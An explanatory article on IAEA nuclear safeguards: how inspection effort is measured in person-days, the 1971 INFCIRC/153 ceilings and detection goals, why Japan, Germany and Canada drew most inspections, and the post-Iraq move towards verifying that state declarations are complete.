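# The IAEA state-level concept and risk-differentiated inspection effort

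## What the IAEA inspects and how it measures inspection effort

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Its Statute, in force since July 1957, requires it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy while ensuring, so far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. The second duty grew into safeguards, which are the accounting checks, inspections and monitoring the IAEA uses to verify that countries do not turn nuclear material into weapons. In 2025, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the summary of its yearly Safeguards Statement in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad.

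For two decades from 1971, the IAEA set the amount of inspection mainly by the type of plant and the material inside it, under the same rules for every country. Since the 1990s it has moved towards planning inspections for each country as a whole, which it calls the state-level concept. Some countries now receive less inspection than they would if the IAEA considered only their plants.

### Diversion and the duty to accept inspectors

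Safeguards exist to detect diversion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), which has no legal force but sets the agency's vocabulary, defines diversion, for most countries, as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, "or for purposes unknown". Material that has left peaceful use without an explanation therefore counts as diverted, even if the agency finds no bomb or plan for one.

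Countries accept this scrutiny chiefly because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in March 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Among its parties, only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, must conclude an agreement with the IAEA that puts all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. In return, Article IV preserves the right of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Without inspection, countries would have to take the promise on trust, because power reactors and weapons programmes use much of the same materials and skills.

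What inspectors may look at in a country depends on the kind of agreement it has signed. The most common is the comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA). It is modelled on INFCIRC/153, a document that the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body of member states, approved in April 1971. A CSA covers all nuclear material in all the country's peaceful activities, including material that the government has failed to declare. In a CSA state, the IAEA therefore aims to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and nuclear material or activities that the state has hidden altogether. Of the 190 states where the agency applied safeguards in 2025, 182 had a CSA, and 138 of those also had an Additional Protocol (AP) in force. This further agreement, based on a 1997 model, gives the IAEA more information and wider access to help it find hidden activities.

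India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements instead. These cover only the reactors, fuel, equipment or other items on an agreed list, which the state must not use for any military purpose. They do not cover the rest of the country's nuclear work. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements. The NPT does not oblige them to accept safeguards, but each has offered a list of civilian facilities from which the IAEA may choose some to inspect. They did so partly because countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against uninspected competitors.

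Inspectors travel less widely than the figure of 190 states suggests. Many countries have little or no nuclear material, and a small quantities protocol for such cases suspends a large part of the usual procedures. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report to member states, the IAEA Director General counted 99 CSA states with such a protocol in June 2025. Nearly all the argument about how much inspection each state gets concerns the remaining CSA states, of which there are roughly eighty.

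### What an inspector does at a site

The operator of a nuclear plant records every receipt, shipment, loss and gain of nuclear material, and the state sends the IAEA reports based on those records. Inspectors first compare the reports with the records. They then count fuel assemblies or containers, measure some of them with radiation detectors, and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also check the IAEA's seals on containers and equipment and review the recordings from its cameras. On some visits they compare the building with the design information the state supplied, because an extra pipe or an unexplained room can matter as much as a missing container.

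The IAEA uses many different checks because a state could hide a diversion in several ways. It could falsify the books by overstating what a plant shipped out or understating what came in. The paper record would then balance, and only a count or a measurement would expose the diversion. It could replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, which a count would miss but a detector would catch. It could also borrow material from another plant for the days of the inspection. Seals and cameras help to detect this because they keep a record of movements between visits.

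Plants that process nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas are harder to inspect. Their measurements always carry some error, so the records and the physical stock never match exactly, and someone could try to hide small thefts over time within the difference. Inspectors therefore rely on statistical analysis of many measurements over a long period, since a single inspection can establish little.

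Inspectors do not measure every item. For fresh reactor fuel, the IAEA gives the example of counting all the items and then measuring enough of them to have a 50% chance of finding a gross defect, meaning an item missing all or most of its declared material. The agency calls this level of checking the intensity of an activity, and how often it repeats the activity the frequency. Increasing either takes more time. Equipment does much of the monitoring between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in operation and more than 24,000 seals verified in 2025.

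### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA decides how much inspection effort is needed partly by considering how large a loss of nuclear material would matter. It measures this with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. A significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium, 10 tonnes for natural uranium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of this fissile isotope.

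For enriched uranium, these figures are for the weight of uranium-235 alone, so the total weight of uranium can be much larger. At exactly 20% enrichment, 125 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, so 10 tonnes of it contain roughly 70 kg. A significant quantity differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for the material a weapon-maker would lose in conversion and manufacture.

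The agency also needs to know how quickly the loss would become dangerous. Plutonium metal is nearly ready for use in a weapon, but before using the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, a state would have to extract it chemically from intensely radioactive material. The IAEA estimates a conversion time for each form of material. Under its Safeguards Criteria, the internal rules for each type of facility, it turned those estimates into timeliness goals, which set how quickly it aims to detect a diversion.

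| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxides and other compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched, natural and depleted uranium; thorium | 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium; 10 t of natural uranium; 20 t of depleted uranium; 20 t of thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

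The conversion times assume, pessimistically, that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested its processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. However, they leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the device. As the top row of the table shows, a fully prepared state could turn diverted plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, well within the one-month goal. The goals are targets for planning inspections and do not guarantee a warning before the components are ready.

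Timeliness goals have a large effect on workload. If a one-month goal means a check about every month, a store of separated plutonium needs about twelve checks a year, a pond of spent fuel about four and a store of natural uranium one. The agency also has to verify a plant's whole inventory over each accounting period, to rule out the gradual removal of small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. A country that reprocesses spent fuel and stores the plutonium will therefore see inspectors far more often than one that mines uranium, even before anyone has formed a view of either government.

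### The person-day of inspection

The IAEA's traditional unit of inspection effort is the person-day of inspection (PDI). One PDI is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for at most eight hours. Two inspectors working at a plant for three days use six PDIs. An inspector who needs only ninety minutes still uses a full PDI, because the definition sets a maximum number of hours but no minimum.

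Person-days are easy to count and reflect how often plant operators have to admit inspectors, but they leave out a growing share of the IAEA's work. They exclude the time analysts at headquarters spend comparing state reports, evaluating measurement data and studying satellite images, of which the agency acquired more than 2,800 in 2025, according to Xinhua. They also exclude laboratory work on samples and the review in Vienna of data transmitted by cameras in plants. A fall in a country's person-days may therefore mean that the IAEA is checking less, or that it has replaced some visits with equipment and desk work. The agency's wider term, verification effort, covers activities both in the field and at headquarters, but it has no single unit.

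Some more recent totals are given in calendar days. Massimo Aparo, the head of the agency's Department of Safeguards, said in a statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International that inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at facilities and other locations in 2023. Calendar days and person-days are different units, so this figure cannot be compared directly with totals from earlier decades given in person-days.

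### Two ways to share out the days

Inspector time is scarce, and it has not grown with the industry. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives totals of 3,011 field verifications and 1,314 locations under inspection for that year. By 2025 there were more than 1,400 locations, but verifications had fallen to just under 3,000. If total inspection time stays fixed, adding days in one country means cutting them elsewhere.

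One way to divide the days is to apply the same rule to every facility of a type, whichever country it is in. If the agency has 80 inspector-days a year for eight identical reactors, four in each of two countries, it spends ten days at each reactor and 40 in each country. The rule need not treat all plants alike, and the IAEA's never did. INFCIRC/153 calls for inspectors to concentrate on material from which a state could readily make weapons. The Safeguards Criteria applied the same rules in every country, on the premise that any state might have the means, perhaps hidden, to make a weapon from material it had diverted.

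The alternative is to spend more days where the agency judges the risk to be higher. Suppose that one of the two countries could build a plant to extract plutonium within two years, while the other would need ten, and that the agency knows the second country's nuclear industry thoroughly. It might then spend 15 days at each reactor in the first country and five at each in the second, which keeps the total at 80 but splits it 60 to 20. The IAEA's present method, which it sets out for each state in a document called a state-level approach, compares countries by technical capability in a roughly similar way and excludes guesses about a government's intentions.

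Under a uniform rule, a government can work out its own inspection load in advance, and no official has to pass judgment on it. But the agency may spend most of its inspection days in countries with large, open and well-understood industries, because that is where the plants are. Differentiation frees some of those days for other countries, provided that the judgment of risk is sound. If it is wrong, the agency has withdrawn inspectors from a place that needed them. The agency also has to make that judgment about its own members, the governments it inspects.

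### Who decides

Three bodies share authority over safeguards. The General Conference, the yearly assembly of all IAEA members, passes resolutions on safeguards, asks the Director General for reports, and elects some members of the Board of Governors. The IAEA had 181 members in December 2025, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. The conference elected eleven Board members at its 2025 session, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*.

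The Board has 35 members and meets five times a year. It approved the model texts for the CSA and the AP, and it approves the IAEA's individual agreements with states. Every year it receives the Safeguards Implementation Report, which contains the agency's findings and forms the basis of the public Safeguards Statement. Under the Statute, the Board also acts when a state may have broken its agreement.

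The Secretariat, the IAEA's staff under the Director General, makes the day-to-day decisions. It plans the inspections, sends the inspectors, draws the yearly conclusion about each country and writes the state-level approaches. A group of staff with expertise on the country drafts each approach, several layers of management and a departmental committee review it, and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards gives the final approval. The Secretariat consults the country concerned, particularly about practical arrangements for inspections on its territory, and informs the Board of general progress. But the approach is an internal document, and the Secretariat decides how often inspectors will visit a particular country, and how closely they will look, without submitting the decision to the Board for approval.

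## Uniform rules by facility, and why Japan, Germany and Canada were inspected most, 1971 to 1990

Japan signed the first safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1959, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Agreements of that generation covered single plants, shipments of fuel or supply contracts. The NPT extended inspection to all of a country's peaceful nuclear work, and the countries with the most plants to inspect had reason to worry about the burden. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance to them of the offer by the United States and Britain, late in 1967, to accept inspection of their own civilian plants. Once the treaty was in force, the Board of Governors set up a committee to advise on the content of the new agreements. The text that the Board approved in 1971, INFCIRC/153, gives the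 IAEA broad rights to verify nuclear material but limits the time its inspectors may spend doing so.

### The ceilings on routine inspection

Paragraphs 78 to 80 of the IAEA's published text set the limits. Paragraph 78 requires the agency to keep the number, intensity, duration and timing of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Under paragraph 79, even the heaviest inspection regime may be no more intensive than is "necessary and sufficient to maintain continuity of knowledge" of what a plant holds and what moves through it. Paragraph 80 expresses these principles as numerical limits.

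The numbers depend on a unit called the effective kilogram, which weights nuclear material by how useful it would be for making weapons. Under the definitions the IAEA attached to the agreement, a kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so ten kilograms at 90% enrichment count as 8.1 effective kilograms and ten kilograms at 5% count as 0.025. The weight of natural uranium is multiplied by 0.0001, so ten tonnes make one effective kilogram.

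The IAEA may make one routine inspection a year at a site whose stock and yearly throughput are both five effective kilograms or less. For the most dangerous materials, this threshold is close to one significant quantity. Five effective kilograms of plutonium is 5 kg, less than the significant quantity of 8 kg. For uranium enriched to exactly 20%, it is 125 kg, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. The rule is looser for natural uranium. A site could hold 50 tonnes, or five significant quantities, and still receive only one routine inspection a year, though a state would have to enrich that uranium, or irradiate it in a reactor and extract the plutonium, before it could make a weapon.

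Larger sites fall under one of three formulas. In the table, E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. The text uses man-years of 300 man-days, and a man-day is one person-day of inspection.

| Type of facility | Ceiling on routine inspection per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Site with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One inspection | A small research reactor |
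| Reactor or sealed store | One sixth of a man-year | Power reactor: 50 person-days |
| Other plant with plutonium, or with uranium enriched to more than 5% | 30 × √E person-days, but never less than 1.5 man-years | Plutonium plant with E = 5,000: about 2,121 person-days |
| Any other plant | One third of a man-year + 0.4 × E person-days | Plant making 500 tonnes a year of 4% enriched fuel, E = 800: 420 person-days |

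The IAEA may spend up to 50 person-days a year (one sixth of 300) inspecting a power reactor, whatever its size. The ceiling for a country with 20 power reactors is therefore 1,000 person-days a year.

A plant that handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year has an E of 5,000, because plutonium counts at its full weight. Thirty times the square root of 5,000 is about 2,121 person-days, which is roughly seven man-years, or nearly six inspectors in the plant every day of the year. The minimum of 1.5 man-years, or 450 person-days, applies to every plant of this type with an E below 225, because 30 times the square root of 225 is 450.

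The inspection ceiling rises with the square root of the plutonium a plant handles, so a plant must handle four times as much before its ceiling doubles. Large plants therefore have a lower ceiling per kilogram. The IAEA may use up to two person-days per kilogram at a plant handling 225 kg, but only about 0.42 at one handling 5,000 kg. Yet diverting a significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is equally dangerous at either plant and harder to detect at the larger one.

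Special inspections, which the IAEA may request when the information from a state is not adequate for it to do its job, do not count toward these limits. The IAEA and the state may agree to change the limits if the Board finds the change reasonable. Within the limits, the agency has some freedom to choose where it uses its inspection days, because paragraph 80 adds up the allowances for all the reactors and sealed stores in a state. Paragraph 82 provides for consultation if the state thinks the IAEA is putting "undue concentration on particular facilities".

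### What the 1971 text let the IAEA take into account

The ceilings set the most that the IAEA could do. Paragraph 81 lists the criteria for deciding how much it would actually do at a given plant:

- the form of the material: whether it is in bulk or in separate items, its chemical composition, its enrichment and how easily someone could get at it;
- the effectiveness of the state's own accounting system, including its independence from the plant operators, the promptness of its reports, and the amount of material that its books cannot explain;
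- the state's nuclear fuel cycle, which is the chain of plants that prepare, use, reprocess and store nuclear fuel, and how far inspectors can check the records of one plant against those of another;
- the state's dependence on other countries, such as the amount of nuclear material it imports or sends abroad for processing;
- technical progress in safeguards, such as better methods of random sampling.

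Three of these criteria (the accounting system, the fuel cycle and the links with other countries) concern the state as much as the plant. The IAEA could therefore have inspected identical reactors in two countries differently without breaking the agreement. It might have spent fewer days at a reactor in a country with prompt, accurate records and no means of extracting plutonium than at the same model of reactor in a country with poor records and a reprocessing plant. The criteria do not include a government's intentions, alliances or conflicts with its neighbours.

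The agreed effort at a plant cannot exceed the ceiling set by the formula, so the IAEA could use the criteria in paragraph 81 only to reduce inspection below it, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out. The IAEA and the state negotiated the figure for each plant and wrote it into a confidential document called a facility attachment. They usually settled well below the maximum. The agreed figure for a reactor could be as high as 50 person-days but did not normally exceed 10 or 15.

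In practice, the ceiling on inspecting a power reactor had little effect on how often inspectors came, since the IAEA was already planning to use only 15 of the 50 days it allowed. The state-specific criteria might have helped set a number between the two, but the agency never fully used them because, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, they are hard to quantify. The agency had formulas for plants and materials, but no one had a formula that converted a well-run accounting office or a heavy dependence on imported fuel into a number of days.

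### How the Safeguards Criteria turned goals into routines

INFCIRC/153 states the aim of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and the deterrence of diversion by the risk of early detection. The committee did not put numbers on these terms. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, that job went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, which worked on it for several years. The significant quantities and timeliness goals described earlier were two of these numbers. The IAEA also needed a detection probability, the chance that its checks will reveal a diversion of a given size, and a false alarm rate, the chance that they will indicate a diversion when nothing is missing. The Office of Technology Assessment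 reported a goal of 90% for detecting a significant quantity of plutonium or uranium-235 in a form directly usable in weapons, with false alarms in no more than 5% of cases.

The higher the required detection probability, the more items inspectors have to measure. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers, and a state would have to empty five to obtain a significant quantity. An inspector who picks containers at random has to measure five for at least a 20% chance of finding an empty one, 13 for a 50% chance and 37 for a 90% chance. Raising the probability by a given amount takes more measurements the higher it already is. It therefore makes sense to reserve high probabilities for the most dangerous material and accept lower ones elsewhere, as in the 50% chance of finding a missing or dummy item among fresh reactor fuel.

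Counting is not enough to verify material in plants that process powders and liquids, because measurement error always leaves a difference between the recorded and measured stock. The IAEA calls this difference material unaccounted for. If σ is the standard deviation of the error, the IAEA can set its alarm at 1.645σ, which a plant with no loss will exceed by chance only 5% of the time. A loss must be another 1.28σ above the alarm for the IAEA to detect it with 90% probability, so the smallest loss it can detect with that probability is about 2.93σ.

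Detecting the loss of 8 kg with 90% probability at the plant handling 5,000 kg of plutonium a year would require a σ of no more than about 2.7 kg. If the plant drew up one balance for the whole year, its measurements would have to be accurate to about 0.05% of that throughput. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the accounting methods in use could not give high confidence of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium each year from a plant reprocessing much more than about 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, with a capacity of about 90 tonnes a year, was near that limit, and whether it met the standard depended on the details of its accounting.

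The IAEA could improve its chances of detecting a loss by lowering the alarm threshold. In the Office of Technology Assessment's example, inspectors at a plant where they have a 95% chance of detecting a 16 kg loss could get a 79% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss, but the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to 21%. They would then have to investigate about one balance in five at a plant where nothing was wrong. Inspectors could also rely more on cameras, seals and checks of the building's design, which close off some ways of removing material. The benefit of these measures is hard to express as a probability, so they do not fit easily into a system that measures success in percentages.

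Whichever method they chose, planners had to do this work separately for each type of facility. An IAEA information booklet on safeguards has separate sections on reactors that refuel while running, fast breeder reactors, stores, plants that make low enriched fuel, plants that handle highly enriched uranium or plutonium, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants. The more detailed Safeguards Criteria prescribed the checks for each type, their frequency and the proportion of items to measure. Inspectors carried out the same list of checks at every facility of that type, wherever it was.

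An ordinary power reactor keeps spent fuel in its cooling pond. The timeliness goal for spent fuel is three months, so inspectors come four times a year. If two inspectors spend a day there on each visit, they use eight person-days. If they need another two days for the yearly check of the whole inventory, the total is twelve person-days, within the 10 to 15 that the IAEA normally agreed for reactors. The planner needs to know the reactor's type and what it holds, but nothing else about the country.

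The IAEA later criticized this way of working. In IAEA (2014), a document on its newer approach, the Secretariat argued that inspectors should concentrate on technical objectives "instead of mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities", and that this would avoid more activities than effective safeguards required.

The IAEA often missed its inspection goals during this period. In 1979 it fully attained only 27% of them, and 60% of those for material directly usable in weapons. By 1984 these figures had risen to 53% and 71%. At major facilities the IAEA attained 63% of its goals in 1986 and 81% in 1990. The Office of Technology Assessment, which collected these figures, blamed problems such as broken cameras, delays in taking samples and staff shortages. A missed goal did not mean that a state had diverted material, and later checks usually showed that the material was still there. But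 inspections were less uniform than the rules, since two countries with identical plants could be treated differently if a camera failed in one of them.

### Why the days went to three countries

The formulas show why inspection effort was concentrated where it was. A country with 20 power reactors, the plutonium plant described above and the fuel plant from the table has a ceiling of 1,000 plus 2,121 plus 420, or 3,541 person-days a year. In a country with only one small research reactor and less than five effective kilograms of material, the IAEA may make one routine inspection a year. Neither calculation includes how likely the government is to build a weapon. The agreed effort in the first country would be below its ceiling, but still much higher than in the second.

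Osirak, the research reactor in Iraq that Israel bombed in 1981, was above the threshold below which facilities were inspected only once a year. Before the attack, the IAEA inspected it three times a year. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that inspections would have increased if the reactor had started operating, because its stock of dangerous material would have grown. Inspection effort depended on the amount of declared material, so a country interested in weapons received few inspections if its declared programme was small.

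The IAEA planned its inspections from the sites that a state had reported, so a country that declared every plant and kept good records was inspected in proportion to its openness, while a concealed plant received no inspections. INFCIRC/153 also confined inspectors on routine visits to the records and to "strategic points" that the agency and the state had agreed in advance. Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told a US Senate committee in June 1981 that inspectors had to train themselves to ignore signs of secret activity in buildings next to the reactor they had come to check. Richter was a critic of the agency, but the text of the agreement gave inspectors little incentive to look around.

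Japan, West Germany and Canada had the largest nuclear industries among the countries that had to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states had no such duty, which left much of the world's most sensitive nuclear industry outside the rules. Each of the three also had features that raised the number of inspections. Japan separated plutonium at Tokai. West Germany had a large and varied industry, whose operators also admitted inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Canada's power reactors refuel while running, so operators move fuel from the core to the spent-fuel pond throughout the year, and inspectors cannot wait for a shutdown to count all the fuel at once.

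Estimates of the share of safeguards spending that went to Japan, Germany and Canada differ. In a letter of 17 January 1995 to the US mission in Vienna, the IAEA put it at some 46% of its safeguards budget. Lawrence Scheinman, a nuclear safeguards specialist at Cornell University, had earlier estimated that the three countries took 55% of safeguards resources. Both figures appear in the Office of Technology Assessment's report and date from the first half of the 1990s, after the system took shape. The difference may reflect different ways of counting as much as a real change. It may also be partly due to an arrangement of the early 1990s under which the IAEA and Euratom began to cut duplicated inspections, which would have reduced the agency's spending in Germany.

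Both figures are shares of the budget, which also pays for equipment and headquarters work, so they are not shares of person-days. Even by the lower figure, 46%, the spending was very uneven. The safeguards budget for 1994 was $68.6 million, so the three countries accounted for about $31.6 million, or more than $10 million each on average. The IAEA was then applying safeguards in over 40 countries, so the others shared about $37 million, or at most $1 million each on average.

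The Office of Technology Assessment made a related complaint about how inspection effort was divided among types of plant. Most of it went to the civilian power industry, which held the most material. Research reactors and laboratories received less, although some of their work was more likely to help a weapons programme. A large stock of low enriched fuel at a power station takes time to count, but a state would need an enrichment plant to make a weapon from it.

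### Burden, money and equal treatment

The industrial countries without nuclear weapons had tried to limit the burden of inspection when they negotiated the agreement, and its clauses reflect their concerns. Inspectors must avoid hampering or delaying a plant's work and may not operate its equipment. The state may send representatives to accompany them. The IAEA must give a week's notice of a routine inspection at an ordinary reactor, and 24 hours' notice at a plant that handles plutonium. If a plant contains a commercially sensitive process, the state can ask the IAEA to draw an accounting boundary around that step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying what happens inside.

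Unequal treatment compared with the nuclear-weapon states was a separate grievance. The American and British offers of 1967 only partly eased it, because a German or Japanese fuel company could still face routine inspections that an American rival avoided.

Budget pressure intensified the argument. Safeguards became the largest programme in the IAEA's budget in the late 1970s, as more countries concluded agreements under the NPT and more plants came under inspection, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's guide *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023). From 1985 the agency's members held its budget to virtually no real growth, while new plants kept coming under inspection. In 1989 the General Conference passed a resolution on who should pay for safeguards, and the Board set up an informal working group to study the issue. The group was still at work in June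 1990, when the Board received a progress report that it later passed to the conference as the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1990).

Members disagreed about the purpose of the budget as well as its size. Many developing countries regarded technical assistance, such as help with nuclear medicine or agriculture, as their return for accepting safeguards, and they pressed the IAEA to let the two programmes grow together. Some members also felt that inspections mattered mainly to the few rich states that paid for most of them. The heavily inspected states had reason to resist a larger safeguards budget because, under uniform rules, it would bring more inspectors to their own plants. The Office of Technology Assessment found that advanced industrial states with large nuclear programmes were often reluctant to accept more safeguards effort at home, particularly if they had to pay for it.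 In 1995 it counted Japan, Germany, Britain and France among the governments that refused to make room in the budget even for the IAEA's unavoidable obligations.

These countries could hardly ask for fewer inspections on the ground that everyone trusted them, because the IAEA would then have had to say which countries it trusted less. But they could support better tools. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed Canada, Japan and West Germany among eight countries that, together with Euratom, ran their own programmes to support the agency's safeguards, at an estimated total cost of $50 million through 1983. The other five were Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Australia and Belgium, so a heavy inspection load was not the only motive for contributing. Japan later proposed and financed a four-year international study of safeguards for large reprocessing plants, whose report came out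 in 1992. Japan was planning such a plant at Rokkasho, and a method that worked at that scale would also save its operators trouble.

### The case for treating everyone alike

The uniform system had defenders because the IAEA offered countries identical agreements. Its *Standard Text of an Agreement* leaves a blank for the state's name and sets out the same treaty obligations for every signatory. A government deciding whether to join the NPT could therefore calculate the maximum inspection effort it would face and see that its neighbour would have the same terms.

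Shifting effort towards suspicious countries would have upset this arrangement. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the IAEA's Statute forbids it to discriminate against member states, so a new distribution of effort would have needed objective criteria. Otherwise the Secretariat would appear to be making a political judgment about which members deserved trust, and governments would suspect others of influencing the result. That suspicion was reasonable. David Kay, a former inspector, suggested in 1992 that the agency might consider the growth of a country's armed forces, its purchases of sensitive equipment, its involvement in regional conflicts or even its human rights record. A Board of 35 governments would probably have struggled to agree on how to score any of these, and the countries that scored badly would have been even less likely to accept the result.

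Some governments on the Board also supported the rule out of self-interest. They were wary of imposing stricter requirements on another country because the IAEA might one day apply the same requirements to them. The NPT already divided countries into those that could keep nuclear weapons and those that had to renounce them. Dividing the second group again, into trusted and untrusted countries, might have weakened support for the treaty.

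There was also a technical argument for uniform rules. Governments change faster than nuclear industries do, and a country with enrichment and reprocessing plants can still make weapons material whoever is in power. If the IAEA relaxed its checks there, it might lose the continuous record on which its later conclusions depended, and rebuilding that record under a hostile government would be very difficult. The Office of Technology Assessment also set out the opposing view, that such a government would have little reason to steal one bomb's worth of plutonium a year while under inspection, because it could withdraw from the treaty and build a large arsenal in the open.

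The history of the three countries gives defenders of the uniform rules some support. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to a paper published by IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs, many observers regarded Japan, Germany, Italy and Sweden as the most likely candidates to acquire nuclear weapons. A risk-based system in 1971 would therefore have sent inspectors to some of the same countries, but it would also have labelled those countries as suspects. West Germany and Japan would have had a strong reason to stay out of the treaty, and the IAEA would have had to remove the label as their reputations improved. Under the uniform rules, they accepted heavy inspection without being labelled as suspects. By 1995, few observers considered Germany, Japan or Canada a proliferation risk, but the IAEA still sent many inspectors there under the rules.

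Critics saw the same facts as evidence of waste. *Controlling the Bomb*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objected that the IAEA repeatedly inspected Germany and Japan, which posed little threat, while it inspected Iraq, which was hiding a weapons programme, relatively few times. It urged the Board to concentrate on the countries that posed the most urgent danger. This description of where the effort went was accurate, but moving the same routine inspections to Iraq would have helped less than the comparison implies, because inspectors at declared sites would still have been limited to the agreed strategic points.

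With its existing tools, the IAEA did sometimes catch a problem at a facility it knew about. In the early 1980s Pakistan, which was outside the NPT but had accepted safeguards on its KANUPP power reactor, gained the ability to make its own fuel for the reactor. The agency could no longer be sure that it was tracking all the fuel going in and out, and for two years it declined to certify that Pakistan had diverted nothing, until Pakistan let it install more equipment. To look for an undeclared plant, the IAEA would have needed a special inspection, and before 1991 it had never carried one out at an undeclared site.

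## From Iraq to integrated safeguards, 1991 to 2010

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the IAEA uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The agency had been inspecting under comprehensive safeguards agreements for about twenty years, and Iraq, a party to the NPT, had signed one on the INFCIRC/153 model. Inspectors had regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared and found it in place, while Iraq worked to enrich uranium at locations it had not reported. *Present Status and Future of International Safeguards*, an IAEA speech given in Tokyo in about 2003, acknowledged that this "completely clandestine programme" had gone ahead despite the agency's successful checks of declared material.

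The inspectors' findings were accurate, but they covered only what Iraq had chosen to report. Safeguards officials call a state's declaration correct if the material it lists is present in the stated amount and form, and complete if it includes everything the state had to report. Routine checks tested correctness thoroughly, but to test completeness the agency looked for undeclared production only at facilities it already knew about, particularly research reactors.

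In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995), a report to the General Conference, Director General Hans Blix blamed this gap on practical rather than legal considerations. He had told the Board in December 1991 that inspectors could not search a country blindly for secret plants. They needed to know where to look, and some of that information would have to come from the press or member states' intelligence services. Blix accepted that governments might supply information for their own ends, so the agency would have to examine it critically, but he thought refusing it altogether would be a worse mistake.

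### North Korea and the duty to check for completeness

In September 1991, the Board and the General Conference asked the Director General to verify the correctness and completeness of South Africa's nuclear inventory under its new safeguards agreement. South Africa had enriched its own uranium, and in 1993 it disclosed that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Inspectors therefore had to consider what its plants could have produced, as well as what was in its stores. The IAEA later described the experience as positive.

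North Korea resisted the same kind of examination. Every state with a CSA must first send the IAEA an initial report listing all its nuclear material. When inspectors checked North Korea's report, they found an anomaly that made them doubt it was complete, and the IAEA suspected that North Korea had separated plutonium without reporting it. Reprocessing leaves radioactive waste, and samples of that waste could show whether unreported separation had taken place and on what scale. Using satellite images from a member state, the agency identified two undeclared sites where it wanted to take samples, and it requested access through a special inspection.

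On 25 February 1993, the Board called this access "essential and urgent", but North Korea did not grant it. On 1 April, the Board found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no material, and it reported the case to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA reported that North Korea continued to refuse some important technical measures after a fifth round of talks in Pyongyang in June 1996.

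The inspectors had done better in North Korea than in Iraq because their own checks had shown that the declaration was incomplete. But they could carry out a special inspection only if the state let them in. If it refused, the IAEA could only refer the matter to the Security Council, so special inspections were poorly suited to routine use.

In these years the Board clarified what the existing agreements required. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that the agency must ensure that all nuclear material in a CSA state's peaceful activities is under safeguards. It also confirmed the agency's right to make special inspections and made decisions on the early supply of design information for nuclear plants, as the IAEA reported in 1994. In March 1995 it approved a chairman's summary stating that safeguards should verify that declarations are both correct and complete. The aim was "credible assurance"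 that states had not diverted declared material and had no undeclared nuclear activities.

The legal case for this position rests mainly on paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153, which gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. The drafters had rejected a proposal to limit safeguards to the material that a state reported. On a narrower reading, a duty to verify completeness does not create the powers to do so, and the agency may use only the powers that the agreement grants explicitly. In 1995 the IAEA set out both readings, claimed the powers that it thought the agreements contained, expressly or by implication, and proposed to ask states for the others.

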